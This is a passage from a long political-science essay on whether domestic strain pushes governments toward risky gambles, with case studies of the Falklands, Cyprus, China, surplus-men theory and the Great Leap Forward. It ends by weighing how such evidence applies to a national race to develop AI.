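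A war brings a bigger rally in approval than a small crisis, but it also carries more risk. George H. W. Bush won the Gulf War in early 1991 but lost the election in November 1992, and George W. Bush's approval rating fell as the war in Iraq dragged on. Murray argues that statistical studies find little support for diversion because small crises raise approval too little and large ones are too hard to control. Leaders could still misjudge the benefit and be tempted to start a conflict that isn't worth the risk.

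These figures come mostly from American polls, so they are less informative about dictators, whose survival may depend on a few generals. The size of a rally also depends on what the dispute is about. Gibler, Hutchinson and Miller compared many countries and found that conflicts over territory in particular made people identify with their nation. A government with an old territorial grievance might therefore expect a larger rally from a crisis than an American president gets from sending an aircraft carrier abroad.

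### The Falklands

In 1982 Argentina had a grievance against Britain, which had held the Falkland Islands since 1833. Argentina claimed the islands, which it calls the Malvinas. The country was in an economic crisis under a military junta, and on 30 March people demonstrated against the junta. Three days later Argentine troops landed on the islands.

Fravel's 2010 article tests the theory that leaders start conflicts abroad to divert attention from problems at home. He chose Argentina's invasion of the Falklands in 1982 and Turkey's invasion of Cyprus in 1974 because the theory should explain them easily. If it does badly on these cases, there is less reason to trust it elsewhere. He found surprisingly little support for it in either invasion. He also questioned the related claim that countries moving towards democracy are more likely to start wars because their leaders need diversions.

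Argentina declassified thousands of documents in 2012 that strengthen his argument. After the war, a commission under Lieutenant-General Benjamín Rattenbach had questioned the junta, the military planners and the ministers in secret and under oath, and asked them directly about diversion. *Was the Malvinas/Falklands a Diversionary War?* (Schenoni, Braniff and Battaglino, 2019) uses this testimony to reconstruct the decision to invade.

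The timing of Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands doesn't fit the idea that the junta was responding to unrest at home. Senior naval officers testified that the decision to invade dated from late December 1981, and the junta made it formally on 5 January 1982, at least two months before the situation at home deteriorated. The president, Leopoldo Galtieri, had taken office on 22 December and faced no unrest at the time. The planners had intended to land on 15 May but brought the date forward because of a confrontation with Britain over the island of South Georgia, so the demonstration three days before the landing was a coincidence.

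The junta also did not prepare to benefit from a rally in public support, and had no publicity campaign ready. The economy minister learned of the invasion on the morning it happened, and the head of intelligence, who could have organised propaganda, heard only on the night of the landing. Galtieri reportedly told the interior minister only hours beforehand, when the minister came to see him about the trade unions, and asked him to keep it secret.

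Argentina had also behaved aggressively when the junta was popular. In December 1978, a few months after the country won the football World Cup and while its economy was recovering, the navy set out to seize islands from Chile. A storm stopped it about twenty nautical miles from the Chilean coast, and the Pope's mediation prevented a war. The junta had also received a plan to take the Falklands that year.

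The junta members testified after a humiliating defeat, when they had reason to say they had fought for national honour rather than their own popularity. The lack of a propaganda plan could also reflect the need for secrecy, or confidence that the landing would be popular without one. The dates are harder to dismiss, because the planning directives survive.

Even with the new evidence, domestic politics may still help explain the invasion. According to recent historians whom Schenoni and colleagues cite, Galtieri agreed to it in return for the navy's support for his presidency. If so, he accepted a war to satisfy the people who could put him in office or remove him, rather than to distract the public. This resembles the link between elite trouble and conflict in Zhang's data. The 1978 vote can be read similarly. Two of the three members of the junta rejected the Falklands plan then, and a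 different junta accepted one less than four years later. The islands and the grievance were the same, so something about the men or their position had changed.

In *Diversionary War and Argentina's Invasion of the Falkland Islands*, Oakes (2006) offers a different domestic explanation. She argues that a government may choose a diversionary conflict mainly because it can't reform or repress. Both depend on what she calls extractive capacity, the state's ability to raise money and other resources from society. Argentina's was low, so the junta could neither buy off its opponents nor suppress them, and it invaded the islands instead.

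This improves on the simple theory because it explains why most governments with riots don't invade anyone, and it makes the leader's appetite for risk less important than the lack of alternatives. Schenoni and colleagues dispute the claim about repression. The junta had crushed a guerrilla movement between 1976 and 1978 and broke up the demonstration of 30 March, and some officers expected to handle any unrest caused by the war in the same way. They say less about reform, which a government in an economic crisis might not have been able to afford. But the January decision is also a problem for Oakes, unless the unrest that mattered was slow discontent over the economy rather than the March protests.

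Schenoni and colleagues prefer to explain the invasion of the Falkland Islands with prospect theory. Argentina had been losing ground to its neighbours, and its leaders saw the islands as territory taken from the country. People adjust quickly to gains and slowly to losses, so the loss still hurt after 149 years. A small group of officers, cut off from civilian ministries and intelligence agencies that might have corrected them, then accepted a risk that an ordinary weighing of pros and cons would have ruled out. On this account Galtieri, who was fairly safe in office when he decided to invade, is close to the clearest test case for the theory. But the theory can also support the opposite conclusion if the loss that matters is the junta's rather than the country's. The junta accepted mediation with Chile in 1978, when it was secure, and rejected several offers of mediation with Britain in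 the spring of 1982, when it was insecure.

Argentina's 1982 invasion of the Falklands was a gamble. At least six intelligence reports between 1979 and 1981 had warned that Britain would respond with a sizeable force, and just before the landing the general staff judged a proportional British reaction the most likely outcome. The junta knew the risk and invaded anyway. Britain retook the islands in June, and Galtieri lost the presidency within days. According to Strategic Studies Quarterly, Oakes found in her later book that diversionary wars typically increase unrest in the long run.

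### Cyprus

Turkey's invasion of Cyprus had a more obvious outside cause. The island had a Greek Cypriot majority and a Turkish Cypriot minority, and the US Marine Corps University's book *Phase Line* identifies enosis, the idea of uniting Cyprus with Greece, as the real issue. On 15 July 1974, supporters of enosis overthrew the president of Cyprus with the backing of the military government in Athens. Turkey, Britain and Greece had guaranteed the island's independence by treaty in 1960.

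Turkey first asked Britain to act with it. Kazamias, in *The 1974 Coup and the Turkish Invasion*, describes talks in London on 17 July attended by both prime ministers, Bülent Ecevit and Harold Wilson. Britain didn't join, and Turkish troops began landing in Cyprus before dawn on 20 July. Meyer (2000), in *Policy Watershed*, records that Ecevit was announcing the operation on national radio by half past six that morning.

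Turkish troops landed five days after the coup, and Ecevit could not have chosen when the coup would happen, so it explains the timing of the invasion better than anything in Turkish politics does. A leader who wanted a war mainly for the publicity would also have had little reason to offer to share it with Britain, though the offer may have been a formality. Kazamias calls the coup an ideal pretext for an invasion that Turkey had long planned, and Turkey had come close to invading in 1964, before a letter from President Lyndon Johnson dissuaded it. If the plan was that old, the coup gave Turkey the opportunity to invade, but something else made it willing. However, a plan that had lasted through several governments is poor evidence that the troubles of one of them were the reason.

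Ecevit's popularity rose after the landing, but it did him little good. He resigned about two months later, hoping for an early election that would win him a majority. The other parties refused to hold one, and by the following spring his main opponent was prime minister.

### China since 1949

After the United States, China matters most for an AI race, and its leaders have had plenty of reasons to start a conflict abroad as a distraction from trouble at home. In August 2023 Joe Biden called China's economic difficulties a "ticking time bomb" and suggested that they might lead its rulers to do "bad things". Richard Haass, a former president of the Council on Foreign Relations, thought that Beijing might turn to more aggressive nationalism. In *The Myth of Chinese Diversionary War*, Fravel (2023) answered that Chinese leaders had rarely, if ever, started a conflict purely as a diversion, although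 they had faced ethnic revolts, political upheavals and economic shocks since 1949. In earlier work on China's borders, he showed that they had responded to several of these crises by giving up land.

Part of his explanation is that the Chinese state controls public opinion and protest more tightly than most governments do. It has less need to rally the public through a conflict abroad, because it can censor bad news and arrest protest organisers. That control would help less if the trouble came from within the Communist Party's leadership, and Zhang's results suggest that this is the kind of trouble to watch.

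Larison, in *Don't Be Distracted by Alarmism Over a Diversionary War*, points out that American hawks predicted Chinese aggression when China's economy was booming and again when growth slowed. Their forecast therefore doesn't depend on the economy. Larison also argues, in line with the research on rallies, that a war large enough to impress the public would probably make the country's economic problems worse, while a small one against a weak neighbour would mean too little to help the leadership.

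China's past restraint does not guarantee future restraint. The record since 1949 covers only a few leaders, who made decisions under very different conditions, and for most of that time the country was too poor to fight a major power far from its borders. A study that looks for conflicts started purely as a diversion may also set too strict a standard, since leaders usually have several motives. For example, a wish to look strong at home could have been one reason for the 1962 attack on India.

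Fravel's more worrying claim is that insecurity changes how China's leaders respond to other states. He argues that when the economy falters, they feel weak, expect others to take advantage, and become more sensitive to outside challenges. They may then lash out to show strength and deter further challenges, so he warned that pressing China harder during a slump could easily backfire.

Leaders' fear of appearing weak links domestic strain to risk without running through public opinion. This link would also be hard to detect in the data on disputes. If a foreign government sent a patrol into disputed waters and a nervous China responded by threatening force, a researcher would record China as the state that started the militarized dispute, just as in a diversion. If Chinese leaders wanted a diversion, they would look for a quarrel whatever anyone else did. If they are afraid of appearing weak,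 a rival can lower the risk by not testing them in a bad year. The theory of strategic conflict avoidance assumes that rivals will hold back in this way, but a rival that sees a slump as a good time to press its advantage will not.

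## Whether a surplus of men makes states more warlike

A shortage of women can last for decades, while riots and recessions usually pass within a few years. Girls missing from one generation are missing as wives a generation later, when no policy can supply them. The political scientists Valerie Hudson and Andrea den Boer argued in *A Surplus of Men, A Deficit of Peace* (2002) that this kind of strain makes states more authoritarian at home and more willing to fight abroad. They extended the argument in a 2004 book, *Bare Branches*, whose title is a Chinese term for men who will never have families of their own.

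Their argument has four steps:

1. Parents who prefer sons abort, kill or neglect their daughters, so too few women reach marrying age.
2. Scarce women can marry men above them in status, which leaves the poorest and least educated men single.
3. Poor, single young men commit much of a society's violence, and they become more dangerous in groups.
4. Governments come to fear these men. They respond with repression, or they get rid of the men by sending them to distant frontiers, dangerous public works or wars.

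### How many men, and which ones

Without sex selection, 105 to 107 boys are born for every 100 girls. China's family planning commission reported a ratio of 121 for 1993 and 1994, and *Sex Ratios and Crime* (Edlund, Li and colleagues, 2013) puts it at almost 120 in 2000, with little change by 2010. India's ratio was between 111 and 114 in the 1990s, though the northern state of Haryana reached 123. Both countries' ratios have since fallen but remain above normal. China's 2020 census recorded about 111, and India's official sample survey of births gives about 110 for 2018 to 2020.

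A skewed sex ratio at birth affects the marriage market about 25 years later, so the improvement has not helped yet. Chinese men born in the most lopsided years, roughly 1993 to 2010, are now 16 to 33 years old. Hudson and den Boer projected that in 2020 China would have 29 to 33 million surplus men aged 15 to 34, and India 28 to 32 million.

They also suggested that a society with about 120 or more men per 100 women among its young adults is inherently unstable. China was well below that threshold in 2004, when Edlund and colleagues estimate that the ratio for ages 16 to 25 was 106. The ratio must have climbed as the boys of the 1990s grew up. But young men die more often than young women, which normally lowers the ratio by up to five points by the early twenties, so even a generation born with a ratio of 120 may reach adulthood a little below the threshold. The threshold comes from a few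 historical episodes. At the book's launch, described in the Wilson Center's *Is Our Security Threatened by "Too Many Men"?*, the anthropologist Barbara Miller asked how high a ratio is too high, and nobody has a good answer.

The evidence that the poorest men stay single is strong. About 97% of unmarried people aged 28 to 49 in China were men, according to Hudson and den Boer, and roughly three-quarters of unmarried men had not finished high school. Edlund and colleagues compared 2,871 Chinese counties in 2000 and found that a larger share of men had never married in counties with more men.

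Hudson and den Boer draw on criminology and biology to link surplus men with violence. They quote the writer Robert Wright, who reports that unmarried men aged 24 to 35 are about three times as likely as married men of the same age to murder another man. Wright acknowledges that part of this gap arises because violent men are less likely to find wives. Men's testosterone also falls around the time they marry. Experiments show that people often choose bigger risks in a group than alone, and that this effect is stronger among men.

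Hudson and den Boer compare surplus men to dry wood, which needs a spark to burn. They don't claim that surplus men cause violence by themselves. Mass violence can also happen without a surplus of men, as in Rwanda, which had a normal sex ratio in 1994, the year of its genocide.

### Rebels at home and a war abroad

Most of the historical evidence concerns China. The Nien rebellion began in 1851 among bandits in Huai-pei, a poor northern region where flood, drought or locusts struck every three or four years on average. Families killed infant daughters to survive the famines, and the region came to have 129 men for every 100 women. Perhaps a quarter of men in that period could never marry. Some of them took up salt smuggling and then looting, and in 1855 the separate gangs formed an army to overthrow the Qing dynasty. At the rebellion's height, as many as 100,000 men took part. The government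 defeated the rebels in 1868, after adopting foreign weapons and modernising its army on Western lines.

The Portuguese case is different. In the late Middle Ages, noble families left everything to the eldest son, so younger sons had no land and could not marry. They formed armed bands with poorer bachelors and helped João I take the throne. When their piracy and robbery began to threaten him too, he attacked the North African coast, at great expense. By the mid-sixteenth century, almost a quarter of adult noblemen were dying in wars of expansion or civil wars.

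According to *A Dangerous Surplus of Sons?* in The Chronicle of Higher Education, the 2004 book also discusses a rebellion in Taiwan. The Qing had encouraged single men to settle there, and by 1787 they had to send thousands of troops to restore order.

| Case | Men per 100 women | What the men did | Type of conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nien rebellion, northern China, 1851–68 | 129 | Smuggled, looted, then fought the dynasty | Internal revolt |
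| Chinese secret brotherhoods and fighting monks, various periods | No figure | Robbed villages, joined rebellions, sometimes fought for the emperor | Internal |
| Taiwan, 1787 | Very high, no figure | Banditry and revolt against the Qing | Internal revolt |
| Portugal, late Middle Ages | About 112 | Backed a usurper, then fought in Africa | Civil conflict and foreign war |

Portugal is the only case in which surplus men were sent to fight abroad, and it is also the case least like modern Asia. Its younger nobles couldn't marry mainly because of inheritance rules. They also had weapons, military training and influence at court, which landless Chinese farm workers lack. Hudson and den Boer concede that some of the causes in Portugal are absent from China and India.

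In Huai-pei, the famines that led families to kill their daughters also made young men poor, and hungry men rebel in places with normal sex ratios too. The Qing response shows how trouble at home can speed up the adoption of new weapons. But the dynasty was copying arms that already worked and using them against its own subjects, so it was not taking much of a gamble.

Joshua Goldstein, who has written on gender and war, told the Chronicle that Hudson and den Boer were "basically just picking cases that fit". He wanted a study that considered sex ratios alongside population growth, ethnic tension and poverty. Melvin Ember, who ran an archive of anthropological data at Yale, said that a random sample of societies would be a better test and that the data already existed. Hudson replied that skewed ratios were still an emerging problem, so a looser method was appropriate, and that nobody can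 test an idea until someone has raised it. At the Wilson Center she called the case studies a "plausibility probe". That is a fair defence of a first article, but the cases can't show how often a surplus of men led to no conflict, because none of them describes a male-heavy region that stayed peaceful.

### Crime and the price of a bride

Edlund and colleagues later studied the first generation of Chinese boys to grow up under the one-child policy, using data on 30 provinces from 1988 to 2004. Arrests for violent and property crimes rose by 82%, from 3.7 to 6.8 per 10,000 people, while the sex ratio among 16- to 25-year-olds rose by 4%. In their preferred estimate, a 1% rise in the ratio brought a 3.4% rise in arrests, which would explain about 16% of the total increase in crime. This effect is too large to come from extra men alone, because a 1% rise in the ratio could have raised crime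 by at most half a per cent if each man had been as likely to commit a crime as before.

The result depends heavily on the method. When Edlund and colleagues allowed for changes that affected all provinces in the same year, the effect turned negative: a 1% rise in the ratio went with a 0.8% to 1.5% fall in crime. It became positive again only when they also let each province follow its own long-term trend, and even then the margin of error ran from roughly zero to 7%. Migration also complicates the result. Women are more likely than men to leave poor areas, so a poor province can have many men and a lot of crime without one causing the other. Edlund and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by counting people by where they were born.

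The offenders' ages also fit poorly with Hudson and den Boer's argument. Chinese men married at almost 25 on average in this period, so most 16- to 25-year-olds were too young to have failed to find a wife. Edlund and colleagues suggest that these men were competing for future wives. They model the marriage market as a lottery in which men buy tickets. When there is a woman for every man, nobody needs a ticket. As women become scarcer, each man spends more on tickets, until there are about 158 men for every 100 women. Beyond that point, the odds are so poor that men start to spend less.

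A man can become a better match in many ways, including by getting an honest job. The economists Shang-Jin Wei and Xiaobo Zhang argued in 2011 that Chinese families with sons were saving competitively to improve their sons' marriage prospects. They thought this could explain about half of the rise in China's household saving rate between 1990 and 2007. In another paper, they linked skewed sex ratios to the founding of private firms and faster economic growth. So the same pressure that may push some men to steal may push some families to start businesses and others to save, which is close to the opposite of gambling.

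Cameron, Meng and Zhang (2017), in *China's Sex Ratio and Crime*, measured men's willingness to take risks directly. They recruited 712 rural migrants in a prison in Shenzhen, in southern China, and 294 similar migrants who were not in prison. In one game, each man chose repeatedly between a guaranteed 45 yuan (about $7) and a 50% chance of winning a larger sum. Men who had grown up with ten more boys per 100 girls in their age group were 5.2 percentage points more likely to gamble every time.

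The migrants' home areas averaged 114 males per 100 females, compared with a natural ratio of 107. That difference was associated with a rise of 0.84 percentage points in a man's chance of being in prison, which is about a third of the roughly 2.5% imprisonment rate among male migrants in Shenzhen. Cameron and colleagues argue that most of the variation in sex ratios came from differences in how strictly officials enforced the one-child policy, and they found that local ratios before and after the policy were almost unrelated. That makes it less likely that a lasting feature of a place, such as a harsh local culture, explains both its missing girls and its crime.

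Risk-taking explains little of the extra imprisonment. Men who always gambled were 1.1 percentage points more likely to be prisoners, so ten extra boys per 100 girls would add about 0.052 × 1.1, or 0.06 points, to a man's chance of prison through his taste for risk. Ten extra men per 100 women in the current marriage market went with a total increase of about 1.2 points, roughly 20 times as much. The main cause seems to have been money. Brides' families often expect an apartment and a cash gift of around 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), and the scarcity of women went with more theft and drug dealing but not more violent crime. These figures come from the 2017 working paper. The published article (2019) reaches the same conclusions, and Cameron and colleagues issued a four-page corrigendum to it in 2021.

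The Chinese studies therefore support a weaker claim than Hudson and den Boer's. A shortage of women probably leads some men into crime, and it may make men a little bolder. But men who steal to save for a wedding are not much like the Nien rebels, and they have a reason to avoid dying in a war.

### Places with more men and less violence

Hudson and den Boer also cite research on India, where districts with fewer women have more murders. The economists Jean Drèze and Reetika Khera found that the sex ratio predicted murder rates better than poverty, literacy or urbanisation did. Hudson and den Boer repeated the analysis with figures from the 1990s and got a similar result, although it fell just short of statistical significance at the 5% level. Drèze and Khera suspected that patriarchal districts might both value sons more and tolerate more violence, in which case the shortage of women would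 not itself be causing the murders.

Schacht, Rauch and Borgerhoff Mulder (2014), in *Too many men*, looked for every study of sex ratios and violence they could find, and reviewed 20. Nine reported more violence where men were more numerous, nine reported less, one was mixed and one found no link. The tie hides a pattern:

| Studies | More violence with more men | Less violence with more men |
|---|---|---|
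| Comparisons between countries | 0 | 6 |
| India and China | 4 | 0 |
| United States | 3 | 2 |
| Reviews of historical accounts | 2 | 0 |
| Small-scale societies | 0 | 1 |

One of the two historical reviews is Hudson and den Boer's own article. All three American studies that found more violence were about violence against women.

Schacht and colleagues offer a reason why surplus men might be peaceful. When women are scarce, a man with a partner does better to stay and help raise the children, because he would struggle to find someone else. Across 15 small-scale societies, men's reproductive success varied less where men outnumbered women, which suggests less competition, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out there being no relationship. The University of Utah's *More than a few good men* reports a study in which places with more men had more marriage and more involved fathers. Schacht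 (2016) found that crimes related to pursuing women were least common where men were in surplus. There is a hint of this in China too, where Edlund and colleagues found that husbands did more housework when women were scarce.

The comparisons between countries can't settle the matter, because violence removes men. A country with many murders loses men to death and prison, which lowers its ratio of men to women. Few of the countries compared have large numbers of men who are single because of sex selection, and Hudson and den Boer say that Western bachelors, who can have partners and children without marrying, are not surplus men in their sense. So UC Davis' *Male-dominated societies are not more violent, study says*, an announcement of the 2014 review, claims too much when it reports that a surplus of men does not lead to more crime. All the review's studies of India and China, the two countries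 that matter most to the theory, found more violence or crime where there were more men.

Some of the alarm about surplus men rests on weak inferences. Hudson and den Boer describe China's "floating population" of 100 to 150 million migrants as mostly bachelors, but they had no data on how many were married. They cite estimates that 72 to 75% of migrants were men, whereas Edlund and colleagues say unofficial migrants were more often women. They also cite police figures attributing 80% of crime in Beijing to migrants. Migrants are young and poor, live far from their families, and probably attract more police attention than residents do, so their arrest rates would be high even in a country with as many women as men. Manju Parikh, a political scientist quoted in the Chronicle, objected that most migrant workers keep close ties with their villages and send money home every month. Hudson answered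 that bachelors who live together develop their own aggressive norms whatever their families want.

Retellings have also inflated the numbers. Kaup (2006), in a review of the book, gives China 111 million more men than women, while the population totals in Hudson and den Boer's article differ by 41 million. Darnovsky (2007), in *Sex selection is a problem. But a national security threat?*, quotes the feminist scholar Betsy Hartmann, who feared that concern for women's rights would make the "stereotyping and scapegoating" of migrants and of young men in poorer countries more acceptable. Her objection is to how people might use the theory, which could still be true, but it is a good reason to ask for better evidence than migrant arrest rates.

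### From single men to governments

Even if a surplus of men makes them bolder and more violent, their government will not necessarily take more risks. For that to happen, the men's behaviour has to influence the state's decisions.

Surplus men might come to power themselves. The founder of China's Ming dynasty had been a vagrant, a beggar and a rebel, and a man who was unemployed in 1629 later led the revolt that drove the Ming from Beijing. China's surplus men seem to have no way of doing so for now. Sex selection became common in Asia only around 1985, so the oldest men from the skewed generations are about 41, and the Communist Party usually promotes people to its top posts when they are much older. Surplus men are also the least likely to join the party's elite, since most are poor and have little schooling.

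Leaders may also copy the style of surplus men to keep their loyalty. Hudson and den Boer expect governments of male-heavy societies to swagger, take offence quickly and treat compromise as humiliation. They point out that Pakistan's withdrawal from Kashmir in 1999 soon led to a military coup. But the generals who carried out the coup may have had their own reasons to resent the withdrawal. In China, Goldstein argued, the loudest nationalists were students and young professionals on the internet, not unmarried labourers in mining camps. Zhang's results also count against this explanation, because they link disputes abroad to trouble inside the ruling group, and surplus men are far more likely to riot than to split a ruling party.

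Hudson and den Boer put most weight on fear. A frightened government might prefer its surplus men to die in a war far away, which is a stranger motive than that of diversionary war, where the leader wants public support. War would be a very inefficient way to reduce the surplus. If China has 30 million surplus men, a war that killed a million of its soldiers would reduce the total by about 3%. Many of the dead would be the only children of parents who had obeyed the one-child policy, and those parents might become a bigger political problem than the bachelors. Goldstein added that modern wars don't involve "human waves of 20 million unmarried men". Arming these men is also risky. Hudson and den Boer themselves report that many of the leading bandits and rebels of the Ming period had served in the imperial army.

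Governments have cheaper options than war. China had already enlarged its People's Armed Police, which deals with unrest, by 14 divisions to about a million men. Hudson and den Boer quote two analysts who took this as a sign that China's leaders feared trouble at home more than invasion. Other options include dams, railways, frontier settlement and work abroad. Hudson and den Boer discuss nearly all of them, which makes their theory hard to test, because it can explain war as a way to export surplus men and peace as the result of policing them or sending them to build dams. They also predict that male-heavy countries will tend towards authoritarian rule. South Korea's ratio at birth reached about 117 in the early 1990s and Taiwan's was about 110, and both are still democracies, though neither ratio reached the danger line.

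The forecasts about war have not done well. Hudson suggested in 2004 that by 2020 "a very bloody battle" might seem worthwhile to China. In June 2020 Chinese and Indian soldiers fought hand to hand in the Himalayas, and around two dozen died by the two governments' counts. Neither government let the clash become a war, even though both countries had tens of millions of surplus men. This is only one case, and nuclear weapons gave both sides another reason to stop. The 2002 article did better on Kashmir, predicting that India and Pakistan would either continue a war of attrition or fight an open war, but the two had been in dispute over Kashmir since 1947, so anyone could have predicted that without looking at sex ratios. The article was cautious about Taiwan, allowing that deterrence might still work.

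Nobody in this debate has produced the study Goldstein and Ember asked for, which would compare sex ratios with wars between states across many countries. The only study of war among Schacht and colleagues' 20 covers small-scale societies, and it found that those with many war deaths had fewer men. War kills men whatever started it, so this finding doesn't show whether a surplus of men leads to war. War can also cause a surplus of boys. According to the Chronicle, anthropologists have found that warring nomadic groups, which lose many men in battle and may lose women to raiders, sometimes come to prize sons and kill daughters.

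Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *A society with too little women* comes closest to a modern test. The conflict researcher who wrote it studied rural Africa with Carlo Koos, looking at places where polygyny (one man with several wives) leaves other men unmarried. They found that men in polygynous societies were more frustrated and readier to use violence, and they connected this with fighting between ethnic groups, which is again violence inside a country. The article also suggests that surplus men may have contributed to the fighting between Armenia and Azerbaijan, where births became heavily skewed toward boys in the 1990s. It doesn't test this, and the two sides had already fought over Nagorno-Karabakh before those boys grew up.

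Hudson conceded to the Chronicle that her ideas about foreign policy were speculative, though she thought them plausible and urgent. More than 20 years later, there is somewhat stronger evidence that surplus men raise crime in China and India, but the evidence that they make governments warlike has hardly changed.

### Ageing and AI

A population can have too many men and too few young people at the same time, as China's does. The Canadian psychologists Neil Wiener and Christian Mesquida compared the number of men aged 15 to 29 with the number aged 30 and over. They found that since the 1960s, countries with relatively more young men had suffered more deaths in civil wars and wars between states. They therefore expected war to decline this century as populations aged. Goldstein thought they were too optimistic, but Rwanda gives them some support, since in 1994 it had a very young population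 and a normal sex ratio.

By a rough calculation, ageing could outweigh the effect of surplus men on violence. Suppose that a single man is three times as violent as a married one, an assumption that favours Hudson and den Boer's argument, and that five of every 100 young men are surplus while the rest marry. If each married man counts as one unit of violence, the total is 95 + 15 = 110. If the surplus triples to 15 men in 100, the total rises to 85 + 45 = 130. But if there are also a fifth fewer young men, the total is 104, lower than at the start. Today's bachelors will also be middle-aged in 20 years, and middle-aged men commit much less violence.

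China's government seems to have worried more about ageing than about bachelors. In late 2015 it announced that all couples could have two children, largely because the population was ageing, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *China's One-Child Policy Effects on the Sex Ratio and Crime*. Ageing could still push a state towards risk by slowing its growth and so strengthening the fears that Beckley attributes to peaking powers.

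Neither Hudson and den Boer nor their critics apply the argument to AI, and it does not fit an AI race easily. A war could occupy surplus men or kill them. A race to build the most capable AI systems employs a fairly small number of highly educated people, who are the least likely to be short of marriage partners, and does nothing for an unemployed man in a poor village. Machines that replace soldiers or labourers would even remove jobs in the army and on building sites, two of the places where governments have traditionally sent such men.

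AI could not solve the problem by making the country richer, either. Hudson and den Boer argue that prosperity only changes which men end up without wives, because it can't add women. If AI took jobs from low-paid men, they would find it harder to marry, and this might increase the incentive to steal that Cameron and colleagues describe. A nervous government would then have reason to buy more cameras and better software for identifying troublemakers. It would be using existing AI against its own citizens, which would not require it to rush frontier development or skip safety tests on its most powerful systems.

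## Whether evidence about war applies to AI development

Most of the evidence on leaders facing domestic trouble comes from wars, border disputes and crises. Developing AI differs from these in ways that weaken some arguments about strain and strengthen others.

A war gives the public an enemy at once, and any rally follows within weeks. Training a frontier AI system takes months, happens inside a data centre and may produce nothing that voters notice, so it does little for a leader who needs support soon. Wars also force quick decisions. *Risk Decision Making and Intertemporal Choice*, a study of the Taiwan crises of 1955 and 1958, suggests that presidents may accept risks in a crisis because politics makes them think in the short term. An AI programme rarely faces a deadline of a few days. These differences weaken the claim that strain raises risk-taking in AI development, except where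 a government can stage a public triumph like Sputnik, the first satellite, whose signal radio operators around the world picked up in October 1957. A government in trouble might skip tests to hold an AI demonstration on time.

Private companies make many of the decisions about AI, so a president has less control over it than over an air strike. This also weakens the claim that domestic strain leads states to gamble on AI. However, the people who carry out a war often urge restraint. According to the Taiwan study, military advisers may be more cautious than presidents because they understand the long-term risks. AI companies usually gain from speed, so a president who wants to gamble on deregulation may only have to stop restraining them. The role of private firms therefore makes it easier for strain to produce a gamble on safety rules.

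The people running an AI programme may also not see it as a gamble. Generals know that wars can be lost, but experts disagree about whether advanced AI could escape control. *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* contends that people in China see experimental technologies as largely free of risk. It also quotes the technology executive Kai-Fu Lee on dangers that would "scare away risk-sensitive American politicians", which suggests that at least some people in the industry recognise the dangers.

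Suppose a leader has a 50% chance of staying in office, and an AI push would raise it to 60% unless an accident ended the leader's career. A leader who puts the risk of an accident at 1% expects a 59.4% chance of staying in office and goes ahead. If the true risk is 20%, the real chance is 48%, and the leader should have refused. This leader doesn't like taking risks and would have been careful if properly informed. Ignorance of the danger therefore weakens the claim that strain changes leaders' willingness to take risks, but it also removes the fear that might have kept a troubled leader cautious.

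Finally, a foreign war rarely causes the unemployment it is meant to distract from, whereas AI might. A government whose voters blame AI for their lost jobs can slow AI down, which should make strain less likely to produce a gamble. But jobs disappear when businesses adopt AI, not when a laboratory trains it, so a government could protect jobs by limiting adoption and still speed up frontier development. The public may also not ask for a slowdown. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* argues that what outsiders call Chinese enthusiasm for AI is a response to disruption, learned through repeated upheaval.

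### The Great Leap Forward

State-led drives for rapid development resemble an AI push more closely than wars do, because they last for years, promise wealth and often aim to overtake another country. China's Great Leap Forward, which began in the winter of 1957–58, put hundreds of millions of villagers to work on dams, collective farms and steel furnaces so that China could overtake Britain within 15 years. Dikötter uses party archives in *Mao's Great Famine* to estimate that at least 45 million people died unnecessarily between 1958 and 1962. Earlier estimates ranged from 15 to 32 million.

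By 1957 Mao had domestic unrest, a foreign competitor and great confidence in himself, so any of the three could explain the Great Leap Forward. The order of events helps separate their effects. His first attempt, the Socialist High Tide, began in autumn 1955, before the unrest of the next two years and before Sputnik. Dikötter attributes it to Mao's impatience with slow growth. Farmers resisted by slaughtering their animals and hiding grain, and some provinces had famine by spring 1956. Premier Zhou Enlai and the planner Chen Yun then called for a slower pace, and the party abandoned the drive that autumn. Mao's confidence came first, the drive itself caused much of the strain, and the strain at first made the leadership more cautious.

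Mao tried again in late 1957. By then workers had gone on strike, many peasants had left the collective farms, and his Hundred Flowers campaign, which invited criticism of the party, had drawn far more than he wanted. In *Still Pursuing the Historical Mao*, Teiwes lists the strikes, the peasants' withdrawal and poor growth as possible causes but finds emotional ones more persuasive. Teiwes infers, without claiming proof, that Mao had known only success for nearly two decades and needed a new triumph to show his brilliance after the Hundred Flowers failed.

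Mao does not seem to have been gambling for resurrection at this stage. According to Dikötter, the party had united behind him during its crackdown on critics, so he was not about to lose power. He looks more like the leader in prospect theory, who takes risks to escape a loss, if damage to his record of success counts as the loss.

Foreign competition gave the Great Leap Forward its target. In Moscow in November 1957, Nikita Khrushchev announced that the Soviet Union would overtake the United States in 15 years, and Mao replied that China might catch up with or overtake Britain in the same time. Teiwes thinks Khrushchev's boast played a significant role. But Mao had already revived his slogan for faster growth in October, and the competition was not mainly with an enemy. Chinese History for Teachers' *Great Leap Forward Overview* quotes the historians Zhihua Shen and Yafeng Xia, who believe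 Mao's private goal was to build socialism faster than the Soviet Union, then China's main ally. Losing that race would have hurt Mao's pride more than China's security.

Historians disagree about how much of the Great Leap Forward was Mao's doing. Bachman (1991) traces the Leap to the way the bureaucracy made economic policy, while Teiwes found that Mao dominated the process to an exceptional degree. Curran's (1997) review of *The Origins of the Great Leap Forward* describes Jean-Luc Domenach's finding that leaders in Henan province embraced the policy because it helped them defeat local rivals.

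Fear of punishment also drove officials. On 15 January 1958 the party newspaper listed Yunnan among the worst provinces at building irrigation works. The next day Yunnan's leader, Xie Fuzhi, ordered up to half the workforce to work on irrigation and threatened to sack officials who failed. On 19 January the newspaper reported that 2.5 million people in Yunnan were moving earth. Insecurity among officials therefore made the Great Leap Forward more dangerous, even if insecurity at the top didn't start it.

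The Leap also reverses the usual story about diversion, because conflict served the development drive instead of distracting people from its failures. In August 1958 China began shelling islands held by Taiwan's government. Mao argued in *Speech, Mao Zedong at the Fifteenth Meeting of the Supreme State Council* that international tension could mobilise the population and so promote the Leap. The political scientist Christensen similarly concludes that the crisis helped Mao win popular support for his programme. Yang and Sheng Mao dispute this motive in *Unafraid of the Ghost*, stressing Mao Zedong's sense that foreign powers had humiliated China.

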